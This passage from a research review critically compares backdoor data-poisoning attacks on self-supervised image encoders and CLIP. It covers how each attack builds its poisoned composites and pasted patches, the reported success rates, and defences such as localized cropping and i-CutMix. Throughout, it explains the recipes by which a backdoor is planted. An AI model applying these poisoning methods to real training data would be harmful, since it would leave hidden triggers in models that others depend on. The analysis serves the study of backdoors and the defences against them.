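The third view requires the encoder to ignore whatever surrounds the patch, even in images outside the training data. An identity about one pair of vectors cannot establish this. Chen and colleagues add only that the shadow content will collapse because it is "noisy and hard to align" with the reference features.

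Each patched shadow image is paired with many random reference images. If all features have length 1, the average similarity between the patched image's feature $v$ and the reference features is $v^\top \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average reference feature. This is largest when $v$ points along $\bar{u}$, whatever the shadow image shows. If the attacker's term were the only term in the loss, the best encoder would therefore give all patched images the same feature. In actual training, the contrastive loss also pushes the features of different images apart, so how far they collapse has to be measured.

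The paper's evidence on that question is two plots, from which Chen and colleagues conclude that the features collapse toward the reference direction. One shows the singular values of the feature matrix, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. The other follows the features of patched images through training under oracle poisoning, Noisy Alignment and simple pasting.

The plots illustrate compression but don't show that it makes the attack work. If nearly all patched images end up in one category, for whatever reason, their features will vary less. Dai and colleagues found that patched images also cluster under attacks that mostly fail, which is another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues themselves only "hypothesize" that missing compression explains why earlier attacks are weak.

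### From chosen pairs to fixed images

A poisoner cannot choose which views the victim pairs, so Noisy Alignment relies on random crops to produce the pairs. Each poisoned image consists of a whole reference image and a shadow image of the same size with the patch at its centre, placed side by side or one above the other with no gap. The attacker hopes that one crop will fall inside the reference image and that the other will fall inside the shadow image and contain the whole patch.

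Chen and colleagues derived this layout by adapting Zhang and colleagues' crop probability. They also required that the two crops not overlap, but this is redundant because crops inside two separate images cannot overlap.

Noisy Alignment uses the same geometry as CorruptEncoder's recommended layout and has the same chance of producing a useful pair of crops. The two attacks fill the two halves with different content. An earlier design by Liu and colleagues is closer to Noisy Alignment than CorruptEncoder is.

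| Attack | Half without the patch | Half with the patch | Different reference images or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder, patch version (2022) | whole picture of the target category | whole picture from another category | 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| CorruptEncoder (2022) | cut-out object on scenery | more of the same scenery | 3 |
| Noisy Alignment (2025) | whole picture of the target category | whole unrelated picture | about 650 on ImageNet-100 |

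In CorruptEncoder, a crop around the patch shows scenery, such as a lake or a kitchen, so training encourages the encoder to ignore scenery. In Noisy Alignment, the crop might show part of a truck or a bird, which is more like the images the attacker will patch later.

Using separate pictures may have a second advantage. In CorruptEncoder, the same background lies behind both the object and the patch, so both crops can show the same lawn, and the encoder can match them by that lawn. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues warn that any information the views share beyond the patch and the reference content could become this kind of shortcut. Two unrelated photographs offer fewer shortcuts, which would be a reason to use shadow images even if compression played no part.

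The composites are less new than the paper suggests, because PoisonedEncoder's patch version comes close to them. Chen and colleagues added a fixed patch position, tests on larger images and an argument for using unrelated pictures, but did not compare their method with PoisonedEncoder.

### Results against earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues re-ran CorruptEncoder+ on ImageNet-100 as part of their main comparison, which used a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The comparison also covered SSL-Backdoor and two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, CTRL and BLTO. CTRL, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023), adds a faint colour pattern to pictures of the target category. BLTO, from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), trains a network to generate the trigger while simulating the victim's pretraining. The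 table gives the ASRs.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Oracle poisoning (access to training) | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Chen and colleagues claim improvements over SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100 that range from 1.2 percentage points with BYOL to 45.9 with SimSiam. With MoCo v2, the gain over the next best attack, CorruptEncoder+, is 29.7 points. With SimCLR, the gain over BLTO is 13.8 points.

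The BYOL figure counts as a gain only because they adjusted BLTO's result. BLTO's trigger resembles the target category so closely that even a clean encoder assigns many triggered images to it. After correcting for this, they put BLTO at 47.1% with BYOL. The correction is reasonable for measuring how much the poisoning achieves, but an attacker who only wants misclassified images would still have done better with BLTO. BLTO's own paper claims an ASR of 99% on ImageNet-100, although at twice the poisoning rate.

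A gain of 1.2 points would mean little in any case, because the table gives one figure for each attack and method and doesn't show how much results varied across runs or target categories. Saha and colleagues' results for single categories differed more than tenfold. The SSL-Backdoor figures are several times higher than Saha and colleagues' own averages for MoCo v2, so Chen and colleagues can hardly have weakened that baseline.

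The SimSiam result looks more solid because it held up for other categories. Chen and colleagues attacked SimSiam with two to four target categories at once, each with its own patch, and the ASR stayed between 92.7% and 98.3% across six sets of categories. With MoCo v2, a larger encoder did not weaken the attack. The ASR was 86.9% for a ResNet-50 and 90.5% for a small Swin transformer.

The attack was weaker when the target category came from outside the pretraining data. The ASR for MoCo v2 and SimSiam, respectively, was 77.1% and 84.3% with categories from a separate 100-class subset of ImageNet, 59.0% and 52.1% with STL-10, and 42.9% and 49.8% with CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues reported 89.9% for African hunting dogs, which were also missing from their pretraining set, so it is unclear whether Noisy Alignment has any advantage over CorruptEncoder here.

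Chen and colleagues also pretrained on CIFAR-10, where Noisy Alignment reached 73% to 86% and SSL-Backdoor 40% to 69%. They used about 2,500 poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the poisoning rate was about 5%, not the 0.5% they report. BLTO reached about 99% with every method, though a clean encoder already assigned 80% to 90% of its triggered images to the target.

### Is the shadow image responsible for the gain?

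The comparison with CorruptEncoder+ can't settle this because the two attacks differ in more than one way. Noisy Alignment replaces scenery with shadow images, but it also uses hundreds of reference images, while CorruptEncoder+ uses three reference objects and a few support images. Chen and colleagues varied the number of distinct reference images on CIFAR-10 and found that the ASR levelled off only at about 1,000. More varied references could therefore explain much of the gap.

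They also varied the number of shadow images, and the ASR levelled off at around 200. A few hundred different shadow images are therefore enough, but this result doesn't show how well the attack would work without any. A cleaner test would keep the same reference images and fill the other half with scenery, a plain colour or shadow images in turn. They ran no such comparison on encoders trained only on images.

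The closest they came was an experiment with CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that pictures match their captions. They gave 250 patched pictures a caption naming the target category. The attack success rate was 87.1% when these pictures showed the target category and 100% when they showed something else.

This fits the third view, but it has a simpler explanation. In an unrelated picture, only the patch predicts the caption, so the encoder has to learn the patch but doesn't have to learn to ignore anything else. The order also reversed in another CLIP experiment, where Chen and colleagues inserted poisons designed for image-only training. Pasting reached 99.9% and Noisy Alignment 91.3%.

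One ablation is hard to explain under either the second or the third view. Chen and colleagues normally pick one of four arrangements of the two halves at random for each composite, as in CorruptEncoder. When they used any one arrangement throughout, the ASR with MoCo v2 rose from 84.8% to about 98%. Their theory does not predict this 13-point increase, which is almost half the gap between Noisy Alignment and CorruptEncoder+. All four arrangements have the same crop probability and the same content in the two halves. They kept the random arrangement because they expected it to generalise better.

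### Re-tests in 2026

Dai and colleagues provide the best independent evidence that Noisy Alignment works. On CIFAR-10, with truck as the target, its ASR was above 88% with all four methods. On ImageNet-100, it reached about 85% with MoCo v2 and close to 100% with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, although it fluctuated during training. The MoCo v2 figure is almost identical to the originally reported one, and the BYOL and SimCLR figures are well above the original ones. BLTO was the only other attack that did well on both datasets.

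CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder did no better than chance in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Dai and colleagues argue that the many clean trucks in the pretraining data prevent the encoder from associating the patch with the composites. This explanation is doubtful, because Noisy Alignment succeeded despite the same clean trucks, using composites much like those of PoisonedEncoder's patch version. Zhang and colleagues' 96.2% for Greater Swiss Mountain dogs also came from a pretraining set that contained the category. The reference images or some detail of the implementation may matter more.

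The ranking of the attacks may not hold for larger encoders. In a later paper, *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) poisoned a vision transformer trained on the full ImageNet with DINO, another self-supervised method. Four of them had also worked on Noisy Alignment. Before they applied any defence, the seven attacks they tested had an average ASR of 99.2%, so each must have reached at least about 94%. The seven included SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which have no explicit mechanism for suppressing the rest of the image. However, the paper assumes that the attacker controls pretraining, which gives them much more power than adding a few hundred pictures to someone else's data.

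## Does the attack depend on crops that separate patch and object?

Saha and colleagues rejected the idea that their attack works by pairing a view of the patch with a view of the dog. Zhang and colleagues designed their composites to produce such pairs and reported much higher attack success rates. Both groups support their positions with experiments, but they used different kinds of poisoned image, which may explain the conflict.

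### The one-view control

MoCo v2 processes the two views of an image in two separate branches. In the normal attack, both branches crop the same patched image. For their control, Saha and colleagues gave the patched image to one branch, chosen at random, and the clean original to the other, so the patch could appear in at most one view.

In a second version, they also patched random images from any category, another 0.5% of the training set, and for these the patch appeared in both branches. The extra images were meant to teach the encoder what the patch looks like without linking it to the target. If one-sided pairs create the link, this combination should have worked well.

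| Where the patch appears during training | FP on patched images | ASR | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean encoder) | 23 | 0.5% | 47.0% |
| Target images, in one view or both (normal attack) | 461 | 9.3% | 42.5% |
| Target images, in one view only | 52 | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| Target images in one view only, plus random images in both views | 47 | 0.9% | 47.5% |

The control probably produced more pairs with the patch in just one view than the normal attack does. If it had produced fewer, it would prove little. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a centred 50-pixel patch runs from pixel 87 to pixel 137 in each direction, so any square crop with a side of at least 137 pixels, or about 37% of the picture's area, contains the whole patch wherever the crop falls. If crops are square and cover between 8% and 100% of the picture, with every area equally likely, about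 78% of them contain the whole patch. The patch would then appear in just one view in 78% of the control's pairs, compared with 34% in the normal attack, where another 61% would show it in both.

The real patches were at random spots, and fewer crops contain an off-centre patch. But whatever the chance that a crop shows the patch, the control has at least half as many one-sided pairs as the normal attack. Yet the false positives above the clean encoder's level fell from 438 to 29. So with pasted pictures and MoCo v2, one-sided pairs have almost no effect by themselves.

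They might still work in combination, if pairs with the patch in both views teach the encoder to detect it and one-sided pairs then link it to the dog. The second version of the control was meant to test this, but it isn't a strong test. Accuracy on patched images stayed at the clean encoder's level, so there is no sign that 650 random images were enough to make the encoder respond to the patch. The untargeted attack had used ten times as many. The random images also put the patch on every category, which should weaken its link to the target if it matters that the patch appears only with the target, as Saha and colleagues believe.

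The opposite control, with the patch in both views or in neither, would have been a more direct test. If the count had stayed near 461, the attack would not have needed one-sided pairs. Saha and colleagues did not report such a run, and they conclude only that the attack "probably" does not exploit one-sided pairs.

### Changing how training crops the composites

Zhang and colleagues kept their composites the same and changed the augmentations that MoCo v2 applies to each view. The target was the African hunting dog. The accuracies in the third column come from the encoders poisoned with the basic attack.

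| Change to training | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, poisoned encoder | ASR, CorruptEncoder | ASR, CorruptEncoder+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 61.2% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| No random cropping | 32.4% | 31.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Random cropping only, no other alterations | 44.2% | 44.7% | 69.3% | 75.7% |
| Localized cropping | 56.2% | 56.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| ContrastiveCrop | 61.3% | 62.1% | 90.8% | 98.5% |

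Without random cropping, the ASR fell to 2%, no higher than for a clean encoder trained the same way. Both views then showed the whole composite, so the object and the patch appeared together in every view. This suggests that appearing together is not enough for the attack to work.

Low accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the result, although an encoder with 31% accuracy has learned so little that it might not pick up any backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues kept the cropping and removed the other alterations, such as blurring, accuracy also fell sharply, to 44.7%, but the ASR was still 69.3%.

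Localized cropping, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a defence, is the better test because it does less damage to the encoder. It takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region by a fraction δ, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two views then come from neighbouring parts of the picture, so one is unlikely to show only the dog while the other shows only the patch. With δ at 0.2, the ASR fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, the same as for the clean encoder. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 56.3% on the poisoned data and from 60.8% to 56.2% on clean data. Zhang and colleagues consider this loss too large for a satisfactory defence.

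So CorruptEncoder needs crops that can land far apart. This is good evidence for Zhang and colleagues' account, but localized cropping might also stop the attack by keeping the encoder from learning the patch. Neighbouring crops often overlap, and an encoder can match them by whatever detail they share. If that is the cause, an attack that pastes the patch on whole pictures of the target might fail too. Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only on composites, so their results can't rule this out.

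As they loosened the restriction, the ASR rose from 0.8% at δ = 0.1 to 17.1% at 0.3 and 84.1% at 0.5, where accuracy had recovered to 61.0%. The 84.1% ASR is surprising if the attack needs complete separation, with one crop inside the object and the other containing the whole patch and none of the object.

In the earlier example, a 100-pixel object is on the left of a 200-pixel background, and a 20-pixel patch is in the centre of the right half. If δ refers to the side of the crop and the first crop is inside the object, the enlarged region reaches pixel 150 at most, so it cannot include the whole patch, which ends at pixel 160. Complete separation is possible only in the other order, when the first crop fills most of the right half and the second is a small piece from the edge of the object. Such pairs must be much rarer than under ordinary cropping, yet the ASR was nearly as high. Either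 a few such pairs are enough, or partial separation also works, for example when one view shows mostly dog and the other mostly patch. Either way, the crop probability that Zhang and colleagues calculated is a poor predictor of how often the attack succeeds.

ContrastiveCrop also restricts where the crops fall, but based on content rather than distance. During training, it estimates where the object is and crops within a box around it, so that neither view misses the object. This did not weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that, after the first epochs, the box contains both the reference object and the patch. Crops within that box can still separate the two.

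Chen and colleagues tested a blunter restriction against Noisy Alignment: setting the minimum crop ratio to 0.8, which reduced the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%. If the ratio refers to area, every crop of a composite includes at least 60% of the reference image and 60% of the shadow image, so no crop shows only one of them. Removing random cropping altogether gave an ASR of 0.9%.

They take this to confirm that the attack depends on the pairs their layout is designed to produce. Large crops also put the patch and the reference image together in both views far more often than before, and the attack still failed. But accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%, a much larger drop than with localized cropping, and two crops that each cover 80% of a picture are nearly the same picture. The objection about shared detail therefore applies more strongly here.

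### Pasting pieces of other images into the views

Tejankar and colleagues trained with i-CutMix, which weakened the pasting attack without restricting the crops. i-CutMix pastes a random piece of another training image into a view and changes the loss so that the mixed view should match both source images in proportion to the area each occupies.

With a vision transformer trained by MoCo v3, i-CutMix cut the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 242 and the attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 70.6% to 75.6%. On a ResNet-18, it cut false positives from 703 to 124 for MoCo v2 and from 2,080 to 365 for BYOL. Doubling the poisoning rate to 1% on the transformer gave 2,536 false positives without i-CutMix and 434 with it.

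To find out which component mattered, Tejankar and colleagues varied the method for one target, Rottweiler, on the transformer.

| What training pastes into the view | Loss | FP on patched images | Accuracy on unpatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | usual | 1,412 | 70.5% |
| Piece of another image | weighted by area | 268 | 75.6% |
| Piece of another image | usual | 104 | 71.4% |
| Black box | usual | 1,333 | 71.5% |
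| Random noise | usual | 1,480 | 70.5% |

The weighted loss accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the attack weakens without it. The inserted content does have to come from real images. Black boxes and noise cover the patch just as often as pieces of other images do, so covering the patch cannot explain the weaker attack. These figures come from a single category, and the gap between 104 and 268 may be due to chance, but the drop from about 1,400 to either figure is too large to dismiss.

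Tejankar and colleagues suggest that i-CutMix makes the encoder judge the whole image and rely less on small regions. They checked this on clean encoders by pasting small patches from ordinary training images onto other images and counting how many of those images moved to the patch's cluster. With i-CutMix, that number fell by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo v3, so the effect isn't specific to the attacker's patch.

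The usual loss trains an encoder to match a view that contains an inserted piece with a view that doesn't, and the easiest way to do this is to ignore the piece. If the pieces are black boxes, the encoder can learn to ignore them from their colour alone. Pieces of real images share no such simple feature, so the encoder may have to learn to ignore inserted regions in general, including a coloured trigger square on a picture of a dog.

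This result fits Saha and colleagues' account better than the crop account. Random crops could still separate the dog from the patch about as often as before, but the attack lost most of its strength once the encoder relied less on small local cues. However, Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix only on pasted pictures, whereas localized cropping was tested only on composites. The attack might be harder to neutralise with composites, because the crop with the patch contains no dog for the encoder to use instead.

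### What the attention maps add

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two attacks with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. They applied it to patched test images using two classifiers, one built on an SSL-Backdoor encoder and the other on a CorruptEncoder encoder. They cite the maps as evidence that SSL-Backdoor fails to link the patch strongly with the target. Chen and colleagues published similar maps and describe the one for Noisy Alignment as more focused than those for other attacks.

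These maps add little evidence beyond the success rates. SSL-Backdoor's ASR never exceeded 18.3% in Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons, so the patch usually did not decide the classification, and we would expect the maps to highlight something else. A fairer comparison would use only images that both attacks had pushed into the target category. Even then, the maps would show where the trained classifier responds in an image, but not which pairs of views caused it to respond there.

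### Can both groups be right?

The results are compatible if the effect of a one-sided pair depends on what else its two views share. Neither group tested this, so the explanation below is inferred from their separate experiments.

In Saha and colleagues' control, the encoder can match the two views by the dog. Ignoring the patch helps, because a patched view and an unpatched view then get more similar features. The encoder learns to discount the patch as it does other random alterations, such as a change of colour. That would explain why accuracy on patched images was the same as with a clean encoder.

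When two crops from a composite cleanly separate the patch from the object, the model has no such alternative, because the patch is the only thing in its crop that recurs across composites.

On this reading, pasted pictures rely on pairs with the patch in both views, while composites rely on pairs that separate the patch from the object. The frequencies of pairs with the patch in both views support this. In the earlier example, both crops contained the whole patch in about 5% of pairs from a composite. Under the same assumptions about crops, the figure is more than 40% for a centred patch on a pasted picture. If only these pairs mattered, pasting should have been the stronger attack, but it was far weaker in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

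The oracle poisoning that Chen and colleagues used as a benchmark is the closest thing to a direct test. As in Saha and colleagues' control, the patch appears in only one of the two views, but here it sits on an unrelated picture while the other view shows the target. With MoCo v2, this reached an ASR of 97.3%, compared with about 1% in the control. The most obvious difference is whether the patched view also shows the target, but Chen and colleagues also trained for longer, combined the images afresh during training and may have inserted more of these pairs. Those details are unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 97%, and the higher result rules out any general claim that the patch has to be in both views.

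Chen and colleagues' warning about shortcuts fits this argument. They say that pairs showing both the patch and the reference image in both views could harm the attack, whereas Saha and colleagues credit the attack's success to these pairs. Both could be correct about their own poisons. Such pairs would be wasted in a composite, but would be the main source of learning when the patch is pasted onto a picture.

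Two results fit this reconciliation less well. First, CorruptEncoder's attack works even though well-separated crops of its composites can share some background. The background must be a weaker cue than the patch, or the two crops must seldom share it. Second, pasting worked far better in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in Zhang and colleagues'. Pairs with the patch in both views can evidently produce a strong attack under some conditions, but the reconciliation doesn't explain which.

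Repeating the one-view control with different pictures under the patch could settle most of this. One run would put the patch on a second crop of the same Rottweiler, as before, and the other would put it on a crop of an unrelated scene, with everything else held the same. If the reconciliation is right, the first run should again give around 50 false positives and the second many times more. If both counts stay low, one-sided pairs are not what makes composites work, and something else must explain CorruptEncoder's success.

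A second experiment would test the claim about pasted pictures by applying localized cropping to them alone, which is possible because the experimenter knows which images are poisoned. The other 99.5% of the training set would be cropped as usual, so the encoder's accuracy should hardly change. If pasting works because the patch is a constant feature in both views, the attack should still work. If the attack needs crops that separate the patch from the dog, it should fail as completely as CorruptEncoder did.

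## How many poisoned images the attack needs

Most of the experiments described so far used about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues also varied this number for SSL-Backdoor, the attack that pastes the patch on whole pictures of the target category. With MoCo v2, doubling it to about 1,300 raised the average number of false positives (FP) from 461 to 1,683, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 9.3% to 34%. The attack grew weaker as they reduced the poisoned share to 0.2% and 0.1%, and at 0.05%, or about 65 images, the number of false positives was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

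Doubling the number of poisoned images therefore almost quadrupled the effect. Tejankar and colleagues found a smaller gain with MoCo v3 on a vision transformer, where the same doubling raised the ASR from 34.5% to 51.2%. If the attack's success against MoCo v2 rises steeply around 650 poisoned images, small differences in set-up could change the result a great deal, which may be one reason why different groups report such different figures for the same attack.

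A rate of 1% is also the highest that pasting the patch onto existing pictures allows, because an ImageNet-100 category has only about 1,300 pictures. At 0.5%, half of the category's pictures are patched, and at 1% all of them are. Because the experiment changes both numbers at once, the jump to 34% could come from the extra patched pictures or from the missing clean ones, which might otherwise teach the encoder to distinguish patched Rottweilers from unpatched ones.

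### Why the poisoning rate alone is misleading

The poisoning rate is the percentage of all pretraining images that are poisoned, while the category share is the percentage among only those that show the target category. The table gives both for SSL-Backdoor. Saha and colleagues ran the MoCo v2 tests, and Tejankar and colleagues ran the BYOL tests.

| Pretraining set | Method | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Category share | ASR |
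|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | about 65 | 0.05% | 5% | close to a clean encoder |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | about 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| ImageNet-1k | MoCo v2 | about 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 42% |
| ImageNet-100 plus one Food-101 dish | BYOL | 700 | 0.5% | about 100% | 63% |

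A low poisoning rate can still cover much of the target category. On the full ImageNet-1k dataset, which has 1,000 categories and 1.3 million images, a rate of 0.1% meant patching every picture of the target category. On ImageNet-100, the same rate would patch only one in ten. In the standard experiment, a rate of 0.5% covers half of the target category's pictures.

The share of a category that is poisoned is not a reliable measure of dose on its own either. Patching 5% of one category had no effect on MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, while patching 5% of the airplanes in CIFAR-10 gave an ASR of 62% with BYOL. The two tests differ in method, image size and number of poisoned images, so they don't show which difference matters most.

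The Food-101 test comes closest to changing only the category share. Its rate and number of images nearly match those of the standard BYOL experiment, but almost every picture of the target dish carried the patch, and the ASR was 63% instead of 42%. But the probes also differed. Tejankar and colleagues trained the Food-101 probe to tell 101 dishes apart using all 70,700 labelled food pictures, whereas the ImageNet-100 probe had only 1% of the labels. More labels usually strengthened the attack in the original experiments, so they could explain part of the difference in ASR. The ASR also varied by dish, from 86% for deviled eggs and 69% for chicken curry to 52% for steak and 43% for panna cotta.

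### One dog breed and ten cats on the full ImageNet

For the ImageNet-1k test, Saha and colleagues chose Rottweiler as the target. The poisoned encoder produced 1,013 false positives, compared with 52 for a clean one. The ASR is only about 2%, because the validation set has 49,950 pictures from other categories, although the false positive count is high compared with the ImageNet-100 counts.

The ImageNet-1k experiment used the same number of poisoned images, category share and method as the 1% experiment on ImageNet-100, where the average ASR was 34%. One possible reason the ASR was lower on ImageNet-1k is that the encoder still trains on each poisoned image once per epoch, but trains on ten times as many other images in between.

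The finer categories probably matter as well. The patch cut accuracy by 5.3 points more with the poisoned encoder than with the clean one, a difference of about 2,650 pictures. That is well over twice as many as Rottweiler gained, and many of the others were classified as similar dogs. Saha and colleagues list the five categories with the most false positives as Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. If that list runs from most to fewest, at least 5,000 patched pictures, or about 10% of the validation set, were classified as one of these breeds. The encoder may have learned to link the patch with dogs of this general kind, which the ASR for a single breed would mostly not measure.

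They then deliberately targeted a group of categories, ten kinds of cat ranging from Persian and Siamese cats to tigers and jaguars. They patched a tenth of the pictures in each category, again 0.1% of the dataset in total. Five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats. Egyptian cat received 1,538 false positives, tabby cat 608 and tiger cat 561, together about 5% of the validation set.

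Egyptian cat received more false positives with a tenth of its pictures patched than Rottweiler did with all of them. Patched pictures of related categories seem to reinforce one another, so the share patched in a single category understates the effective amount of poisoning. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run, and Saha and colleagues give no false-positive counts for the cats from a clean encoder. Five of the top ten categories were not cats, so much of the effect fell outside the cat categories. A classifier with one broad category for cats would test this attack better, but Saha and colleagues did not train one.

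### Clean pictures can help when there are captions

Zhang and colleagues found that more clean pictures of the target made an attack easier, even though the extra pictures lower the category share, which ought to make it harder. They used CLIP, where the encoder learns from captions as well as images, and poisoned 500 of about 500,000 image-caption pairs, or 0.1%.

An earlier attack by Carlini and Terzis gives each patched picture a caption that names the target category. Its success rate was 94% for street sign and 96% for ski mask, but almost 0% for Rottweiler, komondor and lorikeet. Zhang and colleagues explain that the dataset had few captioned pictures of these animals, so CLIP never learned what their names referred to, and linking the patch to a name did not link it to pictures of the animal.

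In a later experiment, only half of the 500 pairs contained the patch. The other half showed a reference object from the target category with a caption naming it. The attack success rate rose sharply, to 57% for Rottweiler, 61% for komondor and 89% for lorikeet, because the attacker also supplied the missing examples of each category.

### Poisoned images and source pictures

CorruptEncoder builds its poisoned images from cut-out objects, a patch and unrelated scenery. Zhang and colleagues report that its attack success rate rises quickly with the poisoning rate and then levels off. The success rate also rises with the number of reference images, which they attribute to a better chance that the downstream classifier recognises at least some of the reference objects.

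Once an attacker has a few cut-outs, making 650 composites takes little more effort than making 65. SSL-Backdoor, by contrast, needs a new picture of the target category for every poisoned image, so the attacker must find more pictures to increase the dose.

CorruptEncoder does not seem to need a high category share. ImageNet100-A contains about 1,300 clean pictures of the Greater Swiss Mountain dog, twice the number of composites (650), and the attack still reached an ASR of 96.2%. The four targets from ImageNet100-B appeared in the pretraining data only in composites, and their ASRs ranged from 84.3% to 99.4%. These are different targets with different probes, so the results don't rule out a moderate effect of the share.

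### Four attacks at the same poisoning rate

Zhang and colleagues compared CorruptEncoder with three earlier attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They used MoCo v2 and averaged each result over three trials. CTRL, whose trigger is nearly invisible, is only another baseline here.

| Task and target | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A, Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
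| ImageNet100-B, African hunting dog | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet100-B, ski mask | 14.0% | 27.9% | 37.6% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet100-B, Rottweiler | 8.0% | 37.8% | 7.3% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet100-B, komondor | 18.3% | 19.3% | 61.0% | 99.4% |
| Pets, Havanese | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers, lotus | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

CorruptEncoder outperforms the other attacks by a wide margin in every row. The attacks had equal poisoning rates, but PoisonedEncoder, which joins whole pictures, was limited to the same three reference images as CorruptEncoder. Its designers had used 50 in their own patch experiment. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has only three pictures, but it is weak evidence of how PoisonedEncoder would do with several hundred. Noisy Alignment, a similar design, did well with about 650.

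SSL-Backdoor had the opposite advantage, because it used 650 pictures of the target from the task under attack. Pets and Flowers had too few such pictures, so Zhang and colleagues used the same ones several times. The two lowest figures in the SSL-Backdoor column, 1.0% and 4.6%, therefore come from tests with fewer distinct pictures than the poisoning rate suggests.

Zhang and colleagues write that SSL-Backdoor achieves ASRs below 10%, but three of the seven figures in their own results are between 14% and 18.3%. They add that the original false-positive counts also convert to ASRs below 10%. This is true of the MoCo v2 average with 1% of the labels, but the corresponding averages were 16.8% for MSF and 29.1% for BYOL.

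### Why the figures for SSL-Backdoor differ

At the same poisoning rate on ImageNet-100, Tejankar and colleagues measured 14.2% for SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2, 42.0% with BYOL and 34.5% with MoCo v3 on a vision transformer. The 5.5% that Zhang and colleagues report looks very low by comparison.

Much of the gap comes from the encoder. In one group's experiments, with the same ten targets and patches, changing the pretraining method and network raised the average from 14% to 42%. A comparison that uses only MoCo v2 tests SSL-Backdoor where it is weakest. The gap between 5.5% and 14.2% still has to be explained.

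The number of labels cannot explain the gap between the two figures. Zhang and colleagues trained the ImageNet100-A probe on 10% of the labels, and Tejankar and colleagues used 1%. In the original experiments, more labels raised the MoCo v2 average from 9.3% to 12.2%, so the extra labels should have raised Zhang and colleagues' figure, which is the lower of the two.

Zhang and colleagues used a smaller patch, 40 pixels on each side instead of 50, which covers about a third less area and could have weakened the attack. They describe their settings as the same as those of Saha and colleagues, but they give a learning rate of 0.6 for MoCo v2 where Saha and colleagues give 0.06, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

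The choice of target alone can explain the gap. Four of the ten targets in the original experiments had an ASR below 5.5% even with 10% of the labels, so the result for the Greater Swiss Mountain dog could easily be due to an unfavourable choice of target.

Rottweiler allows a closer comparison, because all three groups attacked it with MoCo v2 and about 650 poisoned images. Saha and colleagues' counts convert to an ASR of 9.3% with 1% of the labels and 26.5% with 10%. Tejankar and colleagues' count converts to 22.1% with 1%. Zhang and colleagues report 8.0%, although their encoder saw no clean Rottweilers during pretraining. The ASR therefore varied threefold even though the target, method and number of poisoned images were roughly the same.

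### Stable targets with MoCo v2, unstable ones with BYOL

Tejankar and colleagues reused the ten original pairs of target and patch, and with MoCo v2 the differences between targets were largely repeatable. Tabby cat and American lobster were the two easiest targets in both papers, and ambulance and pickup truck were the two hardest. The rank correlation between the two sets of ten counts is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the later experiments, the ASR ranged from 2% for ambulance to 38% for tabby cat at the same dose.

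With BYOL the correlation is only 0.27. Vacuum cleaner was the hardest target in the original experiments, with 289 false positives, but the second easiest in the repeat, with 3,210. Laptop fell from 1,823 to 356. Chance in training, or a small difference between the two set-ups, can therefore matter more than the choice of target.

The same target, patch, method and number of poisoned images can give an ASR of 6% in one experiment and 65% in another, so comparing one BYOL run at 0.5% with one at 1% shows very little about the effect of the poisoning rate. The averages over ten targets are much more reliable, though still imprecise.

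It also makes Chen and colleagues' higher figures for SSL-Backdoor less surprising (50.9% with MoCo v2 and 70.2% with BYOL). But the MoCo v2 figure is still higher than any the other groups found for a single target at this dose with 1% of the labels, so a lucky choice of target is probably not the only cause.

### What an independent comparison reproduced

Dai and colleagues compared six attacks in 2026. They had designed none of them, which makes their study a useful check. Only Noisy Alignment and BLTO did well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and BLTO lost about ten points on the larger ImageNet-100 images. CTRL worked on CIFAR-10 with three of the four pretraining methods, but both it and SSL-Backdoor failed on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues did not try PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100 because both had already failed on CIFAR-10.

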